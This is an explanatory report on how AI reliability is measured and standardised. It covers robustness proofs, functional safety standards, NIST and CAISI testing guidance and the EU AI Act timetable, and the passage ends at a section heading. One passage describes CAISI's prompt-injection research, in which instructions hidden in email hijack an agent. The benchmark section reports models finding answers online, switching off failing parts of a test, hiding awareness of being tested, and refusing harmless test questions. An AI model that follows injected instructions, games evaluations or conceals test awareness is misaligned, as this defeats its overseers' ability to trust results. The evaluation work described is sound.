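Take a very small model with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that gives a positive decision whenever the score 2*a* − *b* is above zero. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 the score is 1. Now let each input shift by up to *e* in either direction. The score is lowest when *a* falls by *e* and *b* rises by *e*:

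2(1 − *e*) − (1 + *e*) = 1 − 3*e*.

This is above zero as long as *e* is less than 1/3, so the decision then stays positive for every combination of shifts. No number of ordinary tests could establish that, because there are infinitely many combinations.

The proof is harder for a neural network because it computes its score in stages. Suppose the same model first computes *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − 2*b*, then adds them, which still gives 2*a* − *b*. A fast way to find a lower limit is to work out the range of each intermediate value separately. The lowest *u* is 2 − 2*e* and the lowest *v* is −1 − 3*e*, so the sum is at least 1 − 5*e*. This proves the decision only for *e* below 1/5. The method loses precision because *u* is lowest when *b* is small and *v* is lowest when *b* is large, and *b* can't be both at once.

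ISO/IEC's summary of the standard lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. In this example, the fast method gives a proof at *e* = 0.1. At *e* = 0.25 it reaches no conclusion, although the decision is stable. At *e* = 0.4 a solver could find a counterexample, such as *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.4, where the score is −0.2. An inspector therefore can't treat the lack of a proof as evidence that a system is unstable.

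Both exact and fast methods become less practical as networks grow. In many networks, each neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. An exact solver may have to check both cases for each neuron whose state isn't settled, so the number of combinations doubles with every such neuron. Fifty of them give about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these early, but a large network can have millions of neurons. Fast methods avoid the combinations, but the ranges they compute can get looser at every layer. If each layer made the range 1.5 times wider than necessary, the final range would be about 38,000 times too wide after 26 layers, the number in Google's small Gemma-2-2B. Better methods track some of the links between values, which keeps the ranges tighter. Even so, these proofs suit a small network that reads a few sensors much better than a language model with billions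 of weights.

A successful proof is also limited, because it shows only that the decision stays the same within a region around one input. If the original decision was wrong, the proof guarantees the same mistake throughout that region. A company that proves stability around 10,000 test images has proved nothing about an image outside all 10,000 regions.

### Small changes in language

For a photograph, *e* can be the limit on how much each pixel's brightness may change. If the limit is low enough, people will agree the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no comparable measure. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning.

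Researchers have tried several substitutes. *Lost in Vagueness* cites work that measures a text classifier's robustness by how much word substitution it takes to change its prediction. Other tests introduce typing errors or rewrite whole sentences in a different style. Each is a reasonable definition of robustness for some purpose, but a system may pass one test and fail another. A proof of robustness to synonyms, for example, doesn't cover a user who asks the same thing in a roundabout way. That matters for safety, given how much rephrasing alone changed the risk of a harmful answer in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

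Robustness is also hard to prove for a chatbot because its answers are hard to compare. A classifier's decision either changes or stays the same, but a chatbot can give two differently worded answers that are equally good, or two nearly identical answers of which one contains a dangerous error. Proving that an answer "stays the same" would first require a reliable way to judge whether two answers are equivalent. If another AI model makes that judgement, the proof is only as reliable as that model's judgements.

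### Gaps in the robustness standards

According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the European technical report on neural networks defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No real system could literally meet this definition. Part 1 of the 24029 series divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones, but gives only an overview. When the paper appeared in November 2025, Europe had adopted Part 1 but not Part 2, and no other international robustness standard. The series covered only neural networks and did not distinguish between different designs or uses.

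The paper compares two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six methods of deliberately altering images. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured the fall in AUROC, but their results are not comparable, because a classifier could resist deliberate attacks and still do badly in a new hospital, or the reverse. A certificate that described both classifiers only as "robust" would not show which kind of robustness had been tested.

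*Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards for shared principles, with a list of likely disturbances for each field and a repository of tests that specialists can update between editions. It supports the proposal with an argument and two examples, but nobody has tried the proposal in a real conformity assessment. Still, the diagnosis is convincing. The repository could also help with the slow pace of standards, as long as someone checks what providers add to it, since providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass.

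The paper described Part 3 of the series as promising and predicted that it would cover deliberate attacks and changes in the data. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is dated 8 December, less than three weeks after the paper. Its stated purpose is to guide people in selecting, applying and managing statistical methods. Such guidance could make tests more consistent without settling which disturbances a particular product must withstand.

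### Failure rates in functional safety

Functional safety takes a different approach and does set numerical targets. IEC 61508, the main international standard on the subject, defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). For example, a protective system might stop a factory robot when a person comes within reach. Stopping the robot in that situation is called a safety function.

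IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with higher levels for more dangerous hazards. For a function that operates continuously or often, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. If engineers had only testing, they could use the 3/*n* rule to work out how long a system must run without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free testing needed | On a single machine |
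|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |

A thousand robots running at once, day and night, could accumulate the operating hours needed for SIL 2 in about four months and for SIL 3 in about three and a half years. But the hours only count if the robots meet a realistic variety of situations, and retraining the model could mean restarting the count.

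The targets are easier to test for functions that people rarely need. If a safety function operates less than once a year, IEC 61508 limits its chance of failing each time it is needed, from below one in ten at SIL 1 to below one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Thirty trials without a failure would be enough for SIL 1, and 30,000 for SIL 4. A simulator could run that many, although the result would depend on how realistic the simulated emergencies were.

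Makers of conventional systems have ways to avoid the 3,400-year wait. For hardware, they use records of how often parts such as relays and sensors fail to calculate how often the whole system will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in specification or design. To prevent these, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of development and checking that become stricter as the safety integrity level rises. Engineers write down what the software must do about each hazard, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. Usually nobody has measured the software's failure rate directly, so confidence in it comes from being able to follow each step and from long experience of which methods prevent mistakes.

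### How TR 5469 treats AI components

Machine learning breaks that chain, and SC 42 and IEC's functional safety committee have worked together on the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards has also published their technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid its use.

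The report gives several reasons why the usual checks fail. A learned model has no written specification, because the training data take its place. Engineers also can't check the protection against each hazard separately. If they add images of people kneeling so that the robot's camera system will recognise them, this may make the system worse at recognising people who carry large boxes. Tests designed around the structure of the code work poorly, since the structure of a neural network doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem. The workplace may also change after training, for example when the staff get new uniforms.

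TR 5469 classifies the role of an AI component by usage level. The levels could apply to a factory robot as follows.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network decides when to stop the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
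| B1 and B2 | Only helps engineers develop the safety system (automated decisions are possible in B1 but not in B2) | A network helps to write or check the control software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but may affect it indirectly | A network steers the robot away from people, so the emergency stop operates less often |
| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A network schedules the robot's jobs |

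A separate classification sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Class I technology fits existing functional safety standards. Class II technology fits them only partly, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared in 2024. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

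Class III is restricted to level D, because the report offers no set of methods that would reduce the risk enough at any other level. The report also restricts components that keep learning during use to level D. These limits are sensible, but much depends on the border between Class II and Class III. No measurement decides where that border falls, so someone has to judge whether the additional methods are good enough.

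For Class II, the report recommends starting from the hazards. Engineers check whether the test data include every dangerous situation they have identified and the reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough data, and whether the results stay stable when the input varies slightly. For the robot, this might mean testing it with people kneeling in dim light, partly behind a pallet. The report then derives the number of tests from the target failure rate and the required confidence, which gives the same large numbers as before. It acknowledges that it isn't feasible during development to prepare enough cases with known correct answers to test every outcome.

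The report also says that, in theory, people could treat a network as Class I if they fully understood its behaviour. But it warns that understanding the middle layers doesn't justify calling the network safe, since something unexplained in another layer could invalidate that conclusion.

### Conventional safeguards around AI

TR 5469 favours designing the whole system to tolerate failures over improving the AI component alone. Engineers can confine the component to a safe range, switch to a simpler backup when something looks wrong, or combine the outputs of several components by vote.

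A safe range is the easiest to justify. A conventional controller could cap the robot's speed and cut the power whenever someone breaks a light beam around it. The network could then choose any movement within those limits, and engineers could assess the beam and the power switch by established methods. The network's own failure rate would hardly matter for this hazard. But tighter limits make the network less useful. If they are too tight, according to the report, the AI component ends up imitating the controller that limits it, and there is little point in having it. The controller must also act early enough, because a heavy arm or a moving car can't stop instantly.

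A backup helps only if the failure is detected. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes this arrangement for cars, where the main functional safety standard is ISO 26262. A monitor that engineers can verify watches an opaque AI component, detects failures that the component doesn't report, and puts the car into a safe state. Suppose the component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. To bring the rate down to the SIL 3 limit of once in 10 million hours, the monitor must catch 99.99% of the failures. By the 3/*n* rule, to show this from tests alone, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 failures without missing any. Engineers can create artificial failures, but these may be easier to detect than real ones. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often make mistakes with high confidence, and that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data.

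Voting relies on the components failing at different times. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict safety requirement among redundant parts that each meet a lower level, provided that the parts are sufficiently independent. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million. If a tenth of the mistakes are shared, both miss about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Two networks trained on similar pictures could easily share mistakes, so it is better to pair a network with a light beam than with another network.

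TR 5469 describes these methods but sets no binding requirements. The TS 22440 series will set them. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. The series is still in draft. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was open for comment until April 2026. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 expected to publish the series within three years and then discuss a second edition, which might become a full international standard.

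Even a finished series would leave out many systems the AI Act covers. TR 5469 uses IEC 61508's definition of harm, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. An unfair rejection by a hiring tool doesn't fit that definition. It is also hard to find a safe state for such a tool, or a simple physical limit like a cap on a robot arm's speed. Cutting off a chatbot mid-conversation with someone in crisis could itself do harm. Employers can still borrow the idea of limiting the AI's role, for example by letting the tool sort applications but not reject anyone. That removes automatic rejections without requiring anyone to measure the tool's error rate, but it works only if recruiters read the whole list.

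## How are NIST and the network of government AI institutes trying to make tests reliable?

The European Union wrote duties for AI systems into law and then asked committees to write standards to support them. The US federal government has instead started with research on how to measure AI systems and voluntary guidance, both from NIST, which expects industry to lead the writing of standards.

NIST's approach goes back to its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", the organisation picks metrics for its most serious risks, tests its systems and records any risk it can't measure. The framework doesn't supply the tests. In August 2026, NIST released a draft method for designing them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification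 and validation). An organisation works through four stages to build an assessment around its own objectives. The method suits almost any kind of AI, but two companies could follow it and build quite different tests for the same kind of product.

### CAISI's mandate and its silence

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the job of measurement to CAISI, a centre at NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

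CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee in March, the agreements provide access before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and permission to attack a model's safeguards in ways the terms of service normally forbid. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

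Few outside testers have access like this, but the public now sees little of what CAISI learns from it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. NIST lists a later post on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so the pause is not total. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models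 in August but had not published it by September.

The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and recent NIST documents therefore refer to "SI".

The secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to a standard than the small budget. Seven laboratories could compare their helmet results because they all knew the test, but nobody else can repeat an evaluation if the government and the company keep its method and results private.

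### Agents: mostly security and identity

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars: industry-led standards for agents, with US leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols (shared rules for how agents communicate with other software); and research on agent security and identity.

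The announcement mentions reliability once, as something people need to be confident of before they adopt agents. NIST's later work on agents has mostly followed the pillars, although NIST doesn't label all of it as part of the initiative.

| Work on agents | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Replies due 9 March 2026, about 400 received | Security |
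| Concept paper on identity and authorisation | Comments due 2 April | Identity |
| Listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors | From April | Adoption |
| Two blog posts on agent identity | 27 August and 27 October | Identity |
| Draft taxonomy of attacks, with a focus on agents | 9 November, comments until 18 December | Security |

The blog posts *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) belong to a series on how an organisation can tell which agent is acting and what it may do. The November draft (NIST, 2026) provides shared terms for attacks and defences, which other standards could use. In March, NIST listed guidelines on agent security as still to come.

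Security overlaps with reliability. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads and then follows, and CAISI has done some of its most concrete measurement work on this kind of attack. It built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a program that searches for successful attacks by varying and improving on earlier ones. The program measures how much searching it takes to find an attack that works on a model. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

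But an agent can also pay the same invoice twice when nobody is attacking it. A secure identity system would show which agent made the payment, but not how often such mistakes happen. A reliability standard for agents would have to measure how often they happen, and none of the work in the table does.

### The benchmark guidance, step by step

CAISI's most direct attempt to make tests reliable is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft on 30 January 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

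*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide for outside testers, builds on the draft of AI 800-2. It keeps much of the draft's approach and covers its first two parts in detail. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU.

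Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a chatbot answers pharmacists' questions. The network advises it to first write down why it is testing and what it wants to measure. If the questions involve both drug knowledge and dose calculations, the laboratory should score the two separately, because otherwise poor arithmetic could look like poor knowledge. It should then look for a benchmark that fits, read some of the questions, and check that they aren't so easy or so hard that different models get similar scores.

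The laboratory also has to consider whether the chatbot saw the questions during training. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they measure the right thing. NIST keeps them private in its own AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS).

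The next step is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The network takes three principles from AI 800-2: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These principles can conflict. Scoring should be the same for every model, but identical prompts may be unfair if one model requires different wording to perform at its best.

Capability elicitation means finding the wording and settings that bring out a model's abilities. A tester who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% set aside until the final run.

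This removes the bias but makes the result less precise. If the pharmacy benchmark has 200 questions, only about 50 remain for the final run. A score of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 5.5 points for all 200. According to a footnote in the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. With 2,000 questions, a tester could tune on 150 and still report a margin of about 2 points. Testers can't do this with small benchmarks, which are common in specialised fields.

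The scoring rule also matters. Suppose the chatbot has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the laboratory lets it try five times.

| Scoring rule | Chance of credit for the question |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 30% |
| Credit if at least one attempt is correct | 83% |
| Credit if most attempts are correct | 16% |

The middle rule may suit a test of whether a model could ever produce something dangerous, while a pharmacist who asks a question only once needs the first rule. All three figures are correct for the same model, so the network wants testers to report which rule they used along with the score. It also wants them to record which company ran the model, because providers may serve the same model with different capabilities.

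Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another AI model. The network recommends checking it against people on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the sample to correct the judge. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + average of (people's score − judge's score) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 300, it passes 273 and people pass 258, so its pass rate is 5 percentage points too high and the corrected score is 85%. If the judge and the people disagree only on the 15 answers that account for this gap, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.9 if the laboratory had used only the people's marks. The method can't correct mistakes that the people make too.

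Before the full run, the laboratory does a small trial run, and it keeps complete logs. Staff then read transcripts for problems that an average score would hide, such as a model finding the answers online or switching off the part of a test it was failing. If the model's reasoning mentions being tested, the laboratory should report that next to the score, but the network warns that a model may know it is being tested without mentioning it.

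The last part of AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting, and AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, provides the statistics for that work. The network's guide recommends margins of error but doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester learns how to produce a sound score but not what anyone can conclude from it.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on how reliable agents are. For this topic, the network's guide refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2.

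### Where the institutes' agreement ends

The network reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of practices and open questions two months later. Its July guide is mainly for tests of what a model can do, and it excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Capability matters for misuse, but a reliability standard mostly needs propensity evaluations, because a chatbot that can give the right dose may still sometimes give the wrong one.

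The guide also leaves out red-teaming and studies of uplift, meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do something compared with, say, an internet search. CAISI has begun to cover uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Several questions remain open even within the guide's scope. The network has not settled whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice. It also doesn't know which steps a laboratory should put first if it lacks the resources to do them all. And it has no robust way to prevent a model from refusing harmless test questions, which lowers the model's score for reasons unrelated to ability. The first two questions would matter a great deal in conformity assessment, where small laboratories would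 have to do the work at a price their customers accept.

Institutes have also tested models together, starting in November 2024 with an exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B led by American, British and Singaporean experts. But the network's guide gives no figure for how much two institutes' results differ when they run the same test on the same model. A standard needs that figure. If one laboratory scores a chatbot at 84% and another at 79%, a regulator has to know whether the five-point gap is ordinary variation or a sign that one of them made a mistake.

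### Turning guidance into standards

NIST is using a pilot project on "zero drafts" to turn guidance into standards. It writes a first draft using public comments, then passes it to a standards body so the committee has a text to work from. This also gives people who can't afford to sit on a committee a chance to influence the text early.

By March 2026, NIST had released outlines for two of these, one on testing and evaluation and the other on documenting datasets and models. It planned to write full drafts and then submit them to standards bodies. International standards usually take about three years, so a text submitted in early 2027 would become a standard around 2030. A good draft could shorten the preparatory stage, but the ballots would still take as long as usual.

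MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation with more than 125 members, proposes that bodies such as ISO set broad objectives by consensus and that organisations like itself turn them into benchmarks, which they can update much more often. It contributes to ISO's 42119 series on AI testing and offers its own AILuminate benchmarks, which cover the safety and security of generative AI.

A shared benchmark could fill a gap, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation define its own measures, and it would at least let a buyer compare two products. But MLCommons leaves open how reliable a system has to be, asking how many nines there should be in "99.9…%" before people trust an AI system to inspect an oil pipeline. Demonstrating each extra nine takes about ten times as many tests without a failure. Updating a benchmark frequently also makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

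MLCommons points to the New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars star ratings for safety. In one large market, the share of five-star cars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades, which shows how strongly manufacturers can respond to a public score. Whether the response is useful depends on the test. Researchers can relate the forces on a crash-test dummy to injuries, but they mostly cannot yet relate AI benchmark results to harm.

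Older AI systems are also hard to test. At a conference in May 2026, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said that standards writers had "barely got our hands around" assurance, measurement and evaluation for early AI systems. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) shows that he was contrasting predictive machine learning, which most organisations still use, with generative AI and agents. A hiring tool that ranks applicants is an example of predictive machine learning. His remark came from a panel discussion rather than a study, but it fits the European committee's slow progress on accuracy.

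*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST (Lane, 2026), notes that there is no shared method for finding out whether AI standards work, and outlines a possible one. The evaluator first spells out how a standard is supposed to achieve its goals, such as more trust or less harm, and then compares organisations the standard affected with similar ones it did not, before and after it appeared. Randomised trials would give the clearest answer but can be extremely expensive, while studies of existing data can be cheap.

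To evaluate ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a researcher could compare certified makers of hiring software with uncertified ones. More careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison could make the standard look more effective than it is. The researcher would also need to know how many qualified applicants each tool wrongly rejects, which companies and committees already have trouble measuring. Lane's report offers a framework for discussion and doesn't evaluate any standard.

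### What a regulator could enforce

Nothing in this programme binds a company, and most of it is still in draft. This is partly deliberate, and reasonably so, because limits for AI, like the stricter helmet limit for small children, could be arbitrary without data to support them.

Even so, a regulator or a government buyer could already turn some of the advice into requirements, such as that a company keep its tuning questions separate from its final test, report margins of error, check automated judges against people, and keep full logs. An inspector can verify each of these from records. The guidance might also affect testing in Europe without a change in the law. The draft of EN 18286 requires tests to follow best practice, and an auditor could cite AI 800-2 or the network's guide as evidence of best practice. The network notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for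 general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

These rules cover how to test, so a company could follow all of them and still report a terrible score. To enforce a result, a regulator would need a specified test, a limit, and a tolerance for differences between laboratories. NIST and the network have not published all three for the reliability of a language model or an agent. Each sector may have to set its own limit, but the network's ten members could measure the tolerance by each running the same test on the same model and publishing all ten scores.

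## How far do legal deadlines run ahead of standards and tests?

NIST can keep its guidance in draft until it is ready, because no company's legal duties depend on it. Europe's standards committee has had deadlines from the start and missed the first two. In 2026, legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the standards that depend most on measurement may still be finished too late.

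### The European timetable

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so they started from a proposal that Parliament and the member states were still changing. According to the JRC, the Commission's research service, the final Act gave providers two years to prepare in listed areas such as hiring, and three years for AI in products that already need a third-party check.

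| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | The committee misses the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request |
| 31 August 2025 | The committee misses the second deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on exceptional measures |
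| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start to apply in listed areas such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products |

The second deadline was hardly realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) came ten weeks before the standards were due and nine months after CEN and CENELEC had warned of delays. It gave them two months to submit a detailed work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the finished standards.

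Sources disagree about some of the 2026 dates. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date legislators adopted the amendment, which can't be right because the text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

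CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval of EN 18286 to June, which fits the vote that closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced publication on 30 July. These may be successive formal steps. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

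### The fast track of October 2025

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

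Skipping the vote saves time, but it means comments from the enquiry don't change the first edition. The committee deals with them in the next version, which it starts preparing after publication. If a national laboratory reported during the enquiry that a test gave inconsistent results, the committee could still publish the test and correct it in a later edition, unless the objection persuaded enough countries to vote against the draft. Drafting by a small group also makes the process less open, and the European Ombudsman has since asked for more transparency.

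EN 18286 did not qualify for the shortcut. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft had too little support in its enquiry, both by number of national members and when votes were weighted by population. The committee received 1,288 comments, more than 20 per page. It scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider its responses to the comments, and the formal vote followed.

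### What the postponement leaves open

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also applies to measurement, because the sixteen extra months will help only if someone uses them to develop the missing tests.

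There may not be enough time even for the formal steps of adopting a standard. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry in December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and no draft is on record yet. The fast track could save some months, but a company selling hiring software would still have little time to apply the standard before the rules start.

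The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably extend it or issue another.

Some systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. The European Parliament and Council allow a provider to keep selling a type of system without meeting the high-risk requirements if it lawfully sold the first unit before the rules applied and has not significantly changed the design since. This suits a machine with a fixed program better than a hiring tool that its provider often retrains. Without a reliable test of how an update affects behaviour, the provider and the authorities could easily disagree about which updates are significant.

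Under the amendment, inspection bodies already approved under certain product laws may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, subject to conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to those products. To continue, they will need approval under the AI Act itself.

One new rule already depends on measuring what a generative system does. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system not intended for this purpose if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

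The law does not specify how low a filter's failure rate must be, and the Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. If users make a million attempts a day and a filter fails once in 10,000, about 100 images will get through daily. An authority would have to decide whether that is low enough, and how many attempts a tester should make before calling an output reproducible.

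### Did immature measurement cause the delay?

There is some evidence that the standards are late because people don't yet know how to measure AI systems. In its June 2025 decision, the European Commission called the subject matter "technically complex and novel". It asked for standards that include, where applicable, testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. It also required them to reflect the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings of science and experience. There are few consolidated findings on the robustness of language models.

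adamleonsmith, a Substack newsletter, includes this problem in its list of causes, noting that the regulator wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The order in which the standards are arriving also fits the explanation, since accuracy and robustness are the furthest behind.

EN 18286 is evidence against the view that standards are late mainly because AI systems are hard to measure. It is a quality management standard, so it doesn't require a new way to measure an AI system, and its drafters could build on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. It still missed both deadlines, failed its enquiry and reached the Official Journal more than 13 months after the second deadline. The standards on logging and human oversight are also late. Other causes must explain at least these delays.

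The delay in the standards has several plausible causes. The law was still changing until 2024. The adamleonsmith newsletter also cites limited resources, a tight timetable and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. ETUC puts the number of eligible participants at 195. Drafting was also slow. Six drafts still needed a special group to finish them 29 months after the original request.

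Standards for much better understood products have also been slow to arrive. The revision of Europe's main cement standard has taken more than a decade, according to adamleonsmith, although engineers have measured the strength of cement for well over a century. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

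In medical devices, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) amended a 2021 list of harmonised standards on subjects such as sterilisation and neurosurgical implants. This is weaker evidence than the cement case because some changes to such lists are routine.

The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement of the AI Act's rules not only to missing standards but also to delays in guidance, national authorities and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. A finished set of test methods would not have solved all of these problems.

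The accuracy standard might provide the best evidence, but it is unclear why the committee split its draft. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group was about to send the Commission a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, the last step before a public enquiry. By August, the committee had split it into two new projects. The drafters may have found the tests inadequate, the Commission may have objected to something else, or the committee may have wanted one standard for each item in the request.

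Immature measurement methods probably explain part of why the standards on accuracy and robustness come last, but not why the whole programme is late. They affect the content of the standards more clearly, since the drafts on quality and risk management leave each provider to set its own limits. The measurement problem may therefore remain even if the committee meets its next deadline.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

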